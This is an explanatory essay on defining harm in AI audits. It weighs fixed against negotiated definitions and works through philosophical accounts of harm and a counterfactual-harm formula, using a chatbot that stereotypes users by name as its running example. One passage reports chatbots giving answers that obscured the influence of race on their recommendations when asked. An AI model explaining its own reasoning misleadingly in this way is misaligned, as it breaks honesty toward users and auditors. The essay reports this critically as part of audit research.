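# Defining harm in AI auditing: fixed standards and negotiated definitions

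## What an AI audit is and why it needs a definition of harm

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour or effects against some standard. An auditor might test whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, or whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Auditors may work inside or outside the organisation that built the system. Auditing is routine in finance, healthcare and food safety but much newer in AI. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in *AI auditing*.

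Auditors of this kind look for harm, so someone must first define it. One view is that people can write a fixed definition in advance and apply it to every system and every person. The rival view is that auditors must work out a negotiated definition with the affected people (those whose lives a system affects, whether or not they use it) and revise it as things change.

### Who audits, and in what steps

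A developer can audit itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes staff who agree a plan with the board, check whether the company's controls against a risk are well designed and work in practice, and report to management and the board. A developer can also hire an outside firm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, a wider trade that includes auditing. Regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups and academics run audits too, often with access only to the public product. Ordinary users also take part. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, found that end users had a significant role in 39.7% of the documents, compared with 46.6% for developers.

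Researchers define "internal" and "external" auditors differently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the audited organisation, so a hired firm is internal. For Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a private firm can be a third party as long as it is free of commercial and political influence. The difference matters because the choice of auditor influences which harms an audit considers. According to Birhane and colleagues, auditors under contract typically try to limit the company's liability and test compliance with corporate or industry expectations, while auditors without a contract start from the harms their own constituents suffer.

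Birhane and colleagues divide the work into four stages, though not every audit includes all of them:

1. In harms discovery, the auditor picks the system, the people who might suffer and the form of harm to look for.
2. In standards identification, the auditor states what the system ought to do, which can be as vague as a principle or as exact as a numerical threshold.
3. In performance analysis, the auditor tests the system against that standard.
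4. In communication and advocacy, the auditor takes the results to the developer, a regulator or the public.

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), follows much the same order for audits in general: objectives, scope and criteria, then evidence, findings, a report and a follow-up. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes the audit from the evaluation, which is the test that auditors run on the model, though people often use "audit" for the testing alone.

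So auditors need a definition of harm before they measure anything. An accountant who audits a company's books takes most of the criteria from law and professional standards. AI auditors often can't do this. The UK government concedes that technical standards for AI are still developing and that it is unclear which ones systems should meet.

An auditor who only checks compliance still relies on a definition of harm, because whoever wrote the rule had some harm in mind. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts audits into ethical, legal and technical ones, and this is true of the legal and technical kinds even though only the ethical kind seems to require a view about harm. For example, under the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline, it is a warning sign if an employer selects applicants from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The harm here is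 an unequal selection rate. An auditor who applies only this rule will find nothing wrong with a tool that humiliates applicants from every group equally, as long as it selects them at similar rates.

### Harm and the words around it

To harm a person or group is, roughly, to leave them worse off or in a bad state. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. In one version, used in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), AI harm is a setback to someone's interests caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system.

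- Risk concerns harm that may yet happen, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a note from the intergovernmental policy organisation, treats it as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be.
- An impact is any effect of a system, good or bad.
- Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, which may or may not harm anyone.
- An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm.
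- A hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm but did not, or has not yet.

People must decide what counts as harm before they can rate the severity of a risk or tell an incident from an ordinary event. The OECD's definition lists injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

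### A chatbot that suggests dishes

Suppose a chatbot guesses people's backgrounds from their names and past conversations. Two users with Ethiopian names ask it what to cook tonight, and both get a list of Ethiopian stews. One is pleased, because most software assumes everyone eats Western food. The other finds the list reductive, because she only asked about dinner and the chatbot based its answer on her ancestry.

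The example adapts one from Cha (2026), *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*. Cha imagines a user who at first enjoys culturally specific food suggestions. After learning to recognise microaggressions (small everyday slights), the user comes to feel reduced by the suggestions.

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that chatbots change their suggestions about food, clothing and rituals according to the user's name. *Whose Journey Matters?* (2024) found that chatbots rely too heavily on links between ethnicity and food when giving travel advice. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization Double Binds*, asked 1,200 Americans which of 60 tasks a chatbot should personalise, and "What should I make for dinner tonight?" came top, at 66%. In the same survey, Black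 respondents worried more than White respondents about both stereotyped answers (6.4 against 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10) and generic ones (6.2 against 4.8). Switching personalisation off therefore removes the worry about stereotyped answers but increases the worry about generic ones.

Wang and colleagues also had people put questions to chatbots through their own accounts in April and May 2025. ChatGPT suggested Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people and Ethiopian food to four. The researchers' artificial prompts had exaggerated the effect of identity. When "Keep in mind that I am Black" was added to the question, the chatbot recommended the film *Black Panther* every time, but only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users got that recommendation. Models can therefore behave like the dish chatbot, and do under test conditions, but most people in the study met the opposite failing and got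 similar suggestions regardless of their identity. The version of ChatGPT involved, GPT-4o mini, is several generations old, so neither result is strong evidence of how often today's chatbots behave this way.

### The case for a fixed definition

Suppose auditors examine two chatbots, using a definition of harm negotiated by each chatbot's own users. They find twelve harms in the first and thirty in the second. Nobody can tell whether the second chatbot is worse or its users are stricter. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that without shared assessment, safety practices are difficult to compare across developers, and problems common to the whole industry stay hidden until something fails. The OECD's experts and policymakers had a similar aim when they deliberated for more than 18 months over their definitions. They wanted regulators in different countries to have the same reference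 points, even if each country still decides which incidents to cover.

Legal uncertainty is another reason to define harm in advance. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying advanced AI, so a company that adopts a system today may learn only after an accident that a judge considers the decision negligent. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to reduce this risk by letting the company show beforehand that it took care. This works only if the standard already exists, because a developer cannot comply with a definition of harm that its users have not yet settled.

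Negotiated definitions of harm are hardest to defend when the people affected do not complain. For *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent some 120,000 artificial requests to popular chatbots, asking which universities or neighbourhoods to consider. The recommendations followed the user's race when the user stated it, and to a smaller but consistent degree when the user mentioned something associated with a racial group. When asked whether race had played a part, the chatbots gave answers that obscured its influence. A student steered in this way sees one plausible list of universities and has nothing to object to. An auditor with a fixed definition and thousands of outputs to compare can find the pattern without waiting for her to complain.

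Even people who notice a harm may not want the job of reporting it. Cha favours negotiation but accepts that the work of correcting a system falls most heavily on users outside the majority. Cha also treats slurs, explicit stereotypes and overt abuse as harms that need no negotiation.

### The case for a negotiated definition

The two dinner lists are identical, so an auditor who reads only the chatbot's outputs has to pass both or fail both. If one user suffered and the other did not, either verdict is wrong about one of them. Sorting users into demographic groups does not help, since these two belong to the same group. Cha claims that such cases are common in personalised systems, whose outputs adapt to a user's history, stated preferences or inferred traits, and that the harm often lies in how a person interprets an exchange given her own life. Tests written beforehand may also fail to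 produce the outputs that auditors need to judge. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared standard tests with the answers that 800 real users got from their own accounts, and found that personalisation changes how the models behave.

Fixed definitions of harm also raise a problem of legitimacy. Whether a well-meant stereotype is harmful or courteous is partly a value judgement, and a standards committee has no obvious authority to make it for everyone with an Ethiopian name. Cha notes a common criticism of audits, that the researchers and practitioners who run them may be remote from the communities that experience the harm. A fixed definition can also look more settled than it is. The UK government hesitates to certify methods of AI assurance because a certificate "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Its concern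 is about audit methods, but it applies fairly readily to definitions of harm.

Finally, affected people find harms that experts have not listed. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with teachers in Hawaii, cites earlier work in which communities identified culturally specific harms that standard evaluations had missed. In *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) describe workshops they ran with 12 members of the public on a Scottish system that predicts who will need emergency hospital admission within a year. The participants' greatest concern was that patients with few resources would get inaccurate scores and therefore a late diagnosis. They wanted to measure this using income or employment status, but the data behind the system contain neither, so testing on those data could not have shown the harm in the form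 that worried them.

The same workshops also give the fixed view some support. Participants named harms easily but struggled to work out how to measure them, and said that a ready-made taxonomy (an organised list of kinds of harm) would be useful. *Queering the Audits* (2026), on auditing by queer communities, also starts from an existing scheme, which researchers originally designed for risks to children online. It uses this scheme because participants without technical training need categories they can apply consistently.

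### Four questions inside one dispute

"Is harm fixed or negotiated?" combines four questions, and answering one leaves the others largely open. Someone may therefore consistently want both a fixed list of harms and a discussion about what counts as harm.

| Question | Answer that suits the fixed view | Answer that suits the negotiated view |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact about who was harmed? | Yes. The chatbot harmed the user who objects or it did not, whatever an audit concludes. | No. Harm is what people agree, after discussion, to treat as harm. |
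| Does that fact depend on the person's own attitudes? | No. The list harmed both users or neither. | Yes. It harmed only the user who minds. |
| Who has the authority to settle the matter for an audit? | A legislature, a standards body or the auditor. | The affected people, alone or with the auditor. |
| Does the answer change over time? | No. | Yes. |

A fixed definition of harm can still depend on users' attitudes. For example, an auditor could say that a chatbot harms a user if it acts on a guess about her background and she would object on learning of it. This definition can be applied unchanged to every chatbot, yet it yields harm for one of the two users and none for the other. The difference in their reactions alone is therefore a weaker argument for negotiation than it seems, though it does rule out a definition that mentions only the chatbot's output.

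The opposite mixture is just as coherent. Someone may believe that stereotyping harms both users, including the happy one, and still want people with Ethiopian names to decide the question for the audit, on the grounds that they know best what the stereotype does. A jury likewise has the authority to settle whether the defendant did it, but its verdict does not make it true. Or someone may doubt that there is any fact about harm in such cases and still want a fixed rule, just as a country needs everyone to drive on the same side of the road even though neither side is correct.

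Time is the easiest of the four to get wrong. When Cha's user turns against the food suggestions, the suggestions may have harmed her from the start without her noticing until now. They may have begun to harm her only when she began to mind them. Or the standards of the people around her may have shifted, so that what used to pass as friendliness now counts as a slight. In the first case, only her knowledge has changed. In the second, the harm is new, but the definition in the previous paragraphs already covers it. Only the shift in standards gives an auditor reason to rewrite the definition, but Cha's description of harm as an adaptive process covers all three cases.

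Systems also change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model or users change their habits. This is a reason to repeat the audit, but it is consistent with using a fixed definition of harm.

### The choices an auditor faces

For someone who has to audit the dish chatbot, the dispute turns into a series of practical decisions, in roughly this order:

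1. Which concept of harm to use, and in particular whether the list must leave a user worse off or whether an insult is enough.
2. What to compare the list with: no suggestions at all, the usual Italian and Mexican ones, or whatever the same person would have got under another name.
3. Who settles the value judgements that the concept and the comparison leave open.
4. Which kinds of harm to look for, and whether to take them from an existing taxonomy.
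5. Which affected people to involve, at what stage and with how much power.
6. How to score an output when one user welcomes it and another objects.
7. How much harm, to how many people, should require a report or a change to the system.
8. When to audit again, and whether to keep the old definition when doing so.
9. What to ask of the developer once the findings are in.

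## Choosing a concept of harm

Most research on algorithmic harm offers little help to an auditor who wants to know whether the list of stews harmed anyone. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, report that the overwhelming majority of articles on the subject never define harm, though they give no count. They think this matters because people disagree about what harm is, and researchers who rely on intuition are likely to miss harms to some groups.

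Philosophers have tried to define harm, mostly by testing proposed definitions against odd stories, such as ones about broken noses and Batman. These stories are useful to auditors because each one shows a kind of case that a definition would leave out of an audit's findings or include by mistake.

### Setbacks to interests

Researchers who do define algorithmic harm usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In the 1980s he described harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". A person has an interest in something if she is better or worse off depending on how it fares. Feinberg's examples include physical integrity, intellectual acuity and tolerable surroundings. On this account, a hiring tool that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant harms her because it sets back her interest in earning a living.

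Feinberg counted "hurts" and "offenses" as harms only when they are bad enough to impede an interest. The woman who finds the stew list reductive may therefore have been offended but not harmed. If she shrugs and cooks something else, she has lost nothing she had a stake in, but she has lost something if she stops asking the chatbot about her health because she no longer trusts it to answer without making assumptions based on her name. An auditor who uses Feinberg's definition has to find out what happened after the insult, and a record of complaints won't be enough to show that.

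### Worse off than otherwise

Feinberg's account compares how someone fares with how she would have fared if the event had not happened. The same comparison, applied to a person's wellbeing as a whole, gives the counterfactual comparative account, which dominates the philosophical debate. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a version in which an event harms a person overall if she would have been better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. A possible world is a way things could have gone, and the closest is the one most like ours. If w₁ is her actual wellbeing and w₀ is her wellbeing in that world, the event harms her when w₁ < w₀, and the size of the harm is w₀ − w₁.

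An event can harm someone in one respect without harming them overall. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury harms her in one respect, even if the goal and the bonus pay leave her better off overall.

Suppose the chatbot would otherwise have offered both women the usual Italian and Mexican dishes, and neither would have minded much. Then the stew list slightly harmed the woman who objected and benefited the woman who was pleased.

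#### Preemption

The best-known problem for the counterfactual account comes from a story by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Without the techniques he learned in anger management classes, Knight would have dismembered Phil instead. Phil would have been worse off if Knight had not choked him, so the account implies that the choking did not harm him, which almost nobody believes. Philosophers call this the preemption problem because one bad event prevents a worse one.

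Suppose a developer releases a chatbot that stereotypes users based on their names, but would have released an openly abusive one if the first had not been ready. On the counterfactual account, the release harmed nobody who would have used the abusive chatbot, so the developer could cite its own worse alternative as a defence.

Hanna replies by changing the comparison for free actions. He asks how the victim would have fared if the agent had not acted on the same fundamental intention. Knight intended to hurt Phil, and without that intention he would presumably have left Phil alone, so the choking counts as harmful. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, counters with a version of the story in which Knight has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If this Knight had not wanted to hurt Phil, he would have tried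 to help him with the bat, which would have been worse for Phil than the choking. Hanna's revised account then implies that the choking was harmless.

Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the counterfactual account, points out that claims about what would have happened depend on context. In many conversations, he says, the natural comparison for being choked is being left in peace. Immerman answers that readers of the story have just been told what Knight would have done instead, and the choking still seems harmful to them.

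Immerman's own, simpler proposal is that an agent harms someone by leaving her worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Phil would have been fine if Knight had done nothing, so Knight harmed him. The proposal also avoids the opposite mistake of counting a benefit as a harm. Suppose someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. The standard counterfactual account implies that the kind words harmed her, but Immerman's does not, because they were better for her than nothing.

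*The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) identifies a weakness in Immerman's account in cases where someone does two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing, Brian would have missed both the song and the kick and been better off, so the account implies that the singing harmed him. In a second case, Alexandra kicks Brianna less hard and sings so beautifully that Brianna enjoys the whole experience more than silence, so the account implies that the kick did not harm her.

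Johansson and Risberg also test some repairs. One compares Alexander's singing with a situation in which he neither sings nor does anything instead of singing. This fails if Alexander is only interested in doing two things at once, because then he would not have kicked Brian either, and the account again counts the singing as harmful. Another repair compares doing only the action in question with doing nothing. As a counterexample, Johansson and Risberg imagine a patient injected with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together and enormous pain separately. Each chemical on its own would have been worse than nothing, so the repaired account implies that both injections harmed the patient, even though together they caused enormous pleasure.

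This objection matters to anyone auditing a chatbot, because its answers nearly always do several things at once. A reply might plan a week of dinners and stereotype the user in the same paragraph. An auditor who asks only whether the whole reply was better than no reply will miss the stereotype, because the dinner plan is useful.

#### Omission and failure to benefit

The counterfactual account also seems to classify some harmless acts as harmful. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman's decision harmed him. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone does not harm them.

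Hanna gives two answers. The first is that the account concerns events, and not giving Robin the Batmobile is not obviously an event. Even if Batman considers the gift and decides against it, he might otherwise have dithered or forgotten, so Robin might have gone without it anyway. The second answer covers cases where Batman really would have handed over the clubs. Hanna accepts that Robin is then harmed, but only slightly. The Joker seems to have harmed Robin too, and he did so only by changing Batman's mind. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they disapprove of it.

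Klocksiem prefers to keep the ordinary verdict. If Robin needed an intervention to be better off, withholding it is a failure to benefit. If Robin was already on course to be better off and someone intervened to stop it, that is more like harm. Hanna replies that this depends on how firm the original plan was. Someone who keeps a gift out of selfishness was perhaps never likely to give it, whereas someone put off by a sneering fashion critic might well have given it otherwise.

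Immerman's account implies that Batman did no harm, because Robin ended up just as he would have if Batman had done nothing. But it also implies that neglect isn't harm. If Bob adopts a dog and ignores it, he has seemingly only failed to benefit it. Immerman accepts this and adds that failing to benefit someone can be far worse than a harm. For example, letting a child drown is worse than treading on a stranger's foot.

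The concept of harm an auditor chooses determines whether unhelpfulness can count as a harm. A generic dinner list is usually no worse than no list, so an auditor following Immerman could report it as a shortcoming but not as a harm.

### Worse off than before, or simply badly off

Under the temporal account, a person suffers harm when she becomes worse off than she was before, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. Zhou (2021) defends this account in *What it means to suffer harm*, while calling it the most unpopular one. Phil suffered harm because he was fine before Knight choked him. Robin did not, because he had no clubs before and still has none.

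A standard objection involves a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline. She is worse off than before she took the drug, yet the doctor surely did not harm her. Unruh answers by distinguishing harm from harming. The patient suffers harm, because she is getting sicker, but it does not follow that the doctor inflicted it. An auditor needs the same distinction, because finding that a chatbot's users have become lonelier does not show that the chatbot made them lonelier.

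Unruh thinks the case of someone born with a painful condition refutes the temporal account. That person has never been better off, so on this account they suffer no harm, however much pain they are in.

Cases like this favour a non-comparative account, on which a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state, regardless of her earlier state or the alternatives. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Seana Shiffrin, the account's best-known defender, starts from the observation that preventing harm seems to matter more than providing a benefit of similar size. This would be hard to explain if harm and benefit were just movements down and up one scale. She also thinks that a justified harm is still a harm. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life has done the right thing, but the patient is still missing a leg, and others have strong reasons to provide pain relief and a prosthetic.

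Shiffrin objects that comparative accounts of harm make too much of trivial losses, such as a billionaire's accidental loss of a thousand dollars. Unruh replies with the example of a professor who takes a drug that lowers her very high IQ by a few points. She is still brilliant and not in a bad state, but she seems to have suffered harm. People also ordinarily treat losses differently from missed benefits, since losses generally give them a claim to compensation.

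Defining harm also requires deciding which states are bad. Elizabeth Harman, who holds a similar view, compares people with a healthy bodily state, so pain, disease and deformity count as bad. Shiffrin points out that many harms do not affect health. Harman's standard therefore leaves a serious gap for AI audits, because a stereotype or an unfair rejection need not make anyone ill.

Unruh's hybrid account combines the two ideas. In its general form, a person with welfare W suffers harm if W < T or W < C, where T is a fixed threshold and C is a comparative baseline. In the version Unruh defends, a person suffers harm if their well-being is below a neutral level (a state of ill-being) or lower than it was before. The man born in pain meets the first condition and the professor meets the second. Unruh thinks both cases share an adverse effect on the person's actual welfare.

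Under the hybrid definition, preventing someone from gaining a benefit may not count as harm, which is a drawback when the definition is applied to AI. Suppose Ann stops Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is neither badly off nor worse off than before, so he suffers no harm. Unruh accepts this, and says that Ann's conduct may still be objectionable because she actively prevented a benefit. Many complaints about algorithms, such as a loan refused or a job advert never shown, are also about benefits that people did not receive.

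Unruh also warns against adding the two kinds of harm, losses and bad states, together. If one person's welfare falls from 15 to 5 and another's has always been −5, subtracting the first person's loss of 10 from her remaining 5 gives −5, which would make the two equally harmed. That is implausible, since the first person is still doing reasonably well. An auditor using the hybrid should therefore report losses and bad states separately.

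### Doubts about the concept itself

Bradley concluded from this record in 2012 that moral theorists should stop appealing to harm entirely. An auditor could partly follow him by reporting pain, lost income and unequal rejection rates without using the word "harm". But an auditor who has to identify incidents as the OECD defines them cannot avoid the concept. Not all philosophers have given up on it, and *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) is a reply to Bradley.

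A milder sceptical view holds that an act is harmful only relative to some alternative. Giving a needy person a hundred dollars is harmful compared with giving two hundred, and beneficial compared with giving nothing. Immerman finds this unsatisfying because it makes nearly every act harmful relative to something. This is less of a problem for an auditor, who can state the comparison, for example that the stew list was worse for this user than a mixed list and better than no answer.

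Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, thinks the usual counterexamples to counterfactual accounts of harm have limited force because they concern special cases. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (*Synthese*, 2026), he argues that these accounts get most standard cases wrong. He claims that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. If so, the comparison these accounts rely on usually has no answer.

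*Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) had raised a related worry. If physical processes are as chancy as the best physics suggests, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate, from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Peet and Pitcovski think the only way to avoid this is a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical scenarios.

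The worry applies to chatbots because they usually choose their words partly at random. There may be no fact about which dishes the chatbot would have suggested to this woman under another name. An auditor can still run the request thousands of times and show that the name changes the odds of certain suggestions. So the argument seems to weaken claims about individuals more than claims about groups. The temporal and non-comparative accounts avoid this problem in classifying someone's state as harm, but an auditor who blames the chatbot for that state still needs an account of causation.

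### How far harm depends on the person's attitudes

Every account so far relies on some measure of how well a person's life is going, and philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it consists of getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Bradley wanted a definition of harm that is compatible with all of these. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the counterfactual account only seems neutral, because people bring in assumptions about wellbeing whenever they assess harm.

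The stew list supports her point. A hedonist would say it did nothing bad to the woman who enjoyed it. A desire theorist would say that depends on whether she wants software to ignore her ancestry. The chatbot may have harmed both women if an objective list of what is good for people includes being treated as an individual. Two auditors can therefore accept the same counterfactual account and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed the woman who enjoyed the list.

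If harm depends on people's attitudes, some strange complaints can count as claims of harm. Diberardino and colleagues note that people can have a stake in almost anything, even things others find unreasonable. If a user has staked his self-respect on never being offered soup, it is hard to say whether a soup recipe harms him. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon gives a reason not to settle such cases by the strength of a person's desire. People may reasonably help others to eat properly even if those others would rather have help building a religious monument.

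Judith Jarvis Thomson would exclude more. She argues that distress which depends on a belief, such as indignation or disappointment, does not by itself give anyone a claim against others, whereas pain and nausea may. The woman who objects to the stews is upset because of what she believes about how the chatbot chose them, so on Thomson's view her distress alone gives her no claim. That conclusion seems too hasty when the belief is true. Diberardino and colleagues instead ask whether the offence is reasonable, which depends partly on how long its cause lasts, whether the person can escape it and whether she sought it out. By that test, a stereotype in an app she can delete is less serious than the same stereotype in software her employer makes her use.

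The opposite difficulty is that people may not mind when they should. Someone who has had little may come to want less, and this is called an adaptive preference. Cara Addleman, in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026), gives as examples women's preferences for sexual subordination under patriarchy and workers' consumerist preferences under capitalism, and argues that such preferences conceal injustice. The woman who liked the stew list may have learned to welcome any recognition at all, or she may simply like Ethiopian stew. An auditor who assumes the first without evidence is being condescending. It would be fairer to tell her how the chatbot chose the dishes and ask whether she still likes the list, though even an informed answer could reflect low expectations.

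Some people do not object because they have no idea that anything happened. Unruh notes that someone can be in a harmed state without feeling any suffering. Feinberg's account also allows for this, since someone can lose a thing she has a stake in without finding out. The student whose chatbot steers her by race is an example. A hedonist would call it harm only if her life turns out less pleasant as a result, but a desire theorist could call it harm because she wanted to attend the best university that would take her.

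### Harms and wrongs

Part of what bothers people about the stew list may be a wrong rather than a harm. Feinberg distinguished harming someone from wronging them, which means treating them unjustly, in a morally indefensible way. Diberardino and colleagues argue that research on AI has largely overlooked this distinction, even where it borrows Feinberg's definition of harm.

People are often harmed without being wronged. Someone who badly injures an attacker while defending herself harms him but does him no injustice. An automated system may justifiably select an employee for redundancy. The best radiation dose a system calculates for a cancer patient may damage the patient's body, and a screening tool may give a false positive, without anyone having acted unjustly.

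Cases of wrong without harm are rarer. Diberardino and colleagues adapt one in which Company A's algorithm rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. She dislikes Company A, would have turned the job down, and happily accepts an offer from Company B. She is no worse off, but Company A still discriminated against her. Their other example is a real algorithm that assigned extra care in a large hospital system. It was biased against Black patients because it used the cost of past care to measure illness. Diberardino and colleagues say it also wronged the White patients who benefited, since the system treated them unjustly too. This claim is less convincing than the job case because it is unclear what injustice a patient suffers by getting more care than he should.

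*No Harm, Still Foul* makes a similar point about slurs. Using one can be wrong even if nobody hears it, because the speaker expresses a morally defective attitude. It is doubtful that a chatbot can express an attitude, but its developer can act unjustly.

The distinction between harms and wrongs affects what an auditor can demand. Someone who is harmed is not always owed a remedy, but a wrong usually involves violating something the victim had a claim to. Diberardino and colleagues worry that calling everything "harm" understates what companies owe. An earthquake can harm people without wronging them, though whoever approved shoddy buildings can wrong the people hurt when they collapse. Finding a wrong therefore takes different evidence, because the auditor has to look beyond the chatbot's outputs to what the developer knew, intended and could have done differently.

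Diberardino and colleagues think both harms and wrongs depend on context, so experts cannot apply even Feinberg's non-moral concept of harm without consulting other people. A diagnostic system that gives no explanation may not harm most patients, but it may seriously harm someone whom doctors have discriminated against before, if it leads her to abandon treatment. Digital vaccine passports look harmless to a designer who has never had reason to distrust medicine, but they can shut people out of places for declining vaccination because their communities have suffered medical violence. People in that position are often best placed to explain how a system affects them.

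These examples give auditors a good reason to consult affected people, but a weaker reason to negotiate the definition. The two patients differ in their histories, which the auditor doesn't know, but "a setback to interests" covers both. Wrongs leave more room for negotiation, because people have to judge what they owe one another, and the auditor can't look that up.

### What each concept lets an auditor record

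The table applies the accounts to two users. One is the woman who objects to the stew list, assuming she was in good spirits beforehand, would not have minded a mixed list and soon got over her annoyance. The other is the student, assuming she would otherwise have heard about better universities and got into one, and is now content at a weaker one.

| Concept | The woman who objects to the stews | The student steered by race |
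|---|---|---|
| Setback to interests | An offence, unless it cost her something she had a stake in | Harm to her interest in education |
| Worse off than otherwise | A small harm | Harm |
| Worse than nothing | Harm only if the annoyance outweighed the use of the list | No harm, if the list was still better than no advice |
| Worse off than before | A small harm | No harm |
| In a bad state | No harm, unless the annoyance was severe | No harm |
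| Hybrid | A small harm | No harm, only a missed benefit |
| Wrong | Possibly, if guessing her ancestry was unjust | Yes, if race was the reason for the worse advice |

The student's column is more worrying because four of the six accounts of harm leave her out, although she lost far more than the woman who read about stew. An auditor who adopts one of those four needs to record wrongs as well, or the audit will miss discrimination that only withholds an opportunity. The counterfactual account includes both users, which is a strong practical reason to use it despite the Knight example. But it includes them only because the table stipulates what each would otherwise have been told, and a real auditor has to work that out.

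## Setting the baseline and calculating harm

On the counterfactual account, whether the stew list harmed the woman who objected to it depends on the baseline, which is the alternative situation that an auditor compares with what actually happened. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* points out that any counterfactual account of harm is incomplete until someone specifies the baseline.

Computer scientists and statisticians have expressed the comparison as formulas. Two auditors who put the same inputs into the same formula will get the same answer, which makes this the most exact form of the fixed view. Some of the philosophical objections to comparative accounts, including preemption, also apply to the formulas, and someone still has to choose the inputs.

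### Causal models in plain words

Even if a trial shows that 80% of patients recover on a drug, it can't show whether a particular patient who died would have lived without it, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it.

Researchers reason about such cases with a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each thing in a situation depends on the others. A simple model of a treatment has one variable for the drug, one for the outcome, and hidden variables for other factors that affect the outcome, such as an allergy. Once the drug and the hidden variables have values, the equations determine the outcome.

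Working out what would have happened takes three steps. First, the researcher uses the actual events to narrow down the hidden variables. For example, if the patient died of a reaction to the drug, she was allergic. The researcher then changes the treatment to "none", keeping the hidden variables the same, and finally recalculates the outcome. Often several values of the hidden variables fit the facts, so the answer is a probability.

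### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used these models to turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. The harm that an action does is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum covers every outcome y* that could have happened under the baseline.

- a is the action someone took, x is the situation beforehand and y is the actual outcome.
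- ā is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- U is utility, a number for how good the result is for the affected person.
- P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened.
- max{0, …} is the person's loss if the default action would have been better for her, and zero if it would not.

Harm is the amount a person can expect to have lost compared with the default action. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To predict harm before acting, one averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

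Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. If utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the baseline is no treatment, expected harm is the probability that a patient dies with the treatment but would have recovered without it.

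| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody. It has no effect on the patients who die after taking it, so they would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills one patient in five, and half of those would have recovered without treatment.

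The last row equals the rise in the recovery rate, from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[benefit] − E[harm]

In any single case, a person's gain minus her loss is the difference between her two utilities, and averaging over all cases proves the theorem. Average results therefore cannot reveal harm, because an action can add equal amounts of harm and benefit without changing the average. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and they model this preference by subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the extra weight harm deserves. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

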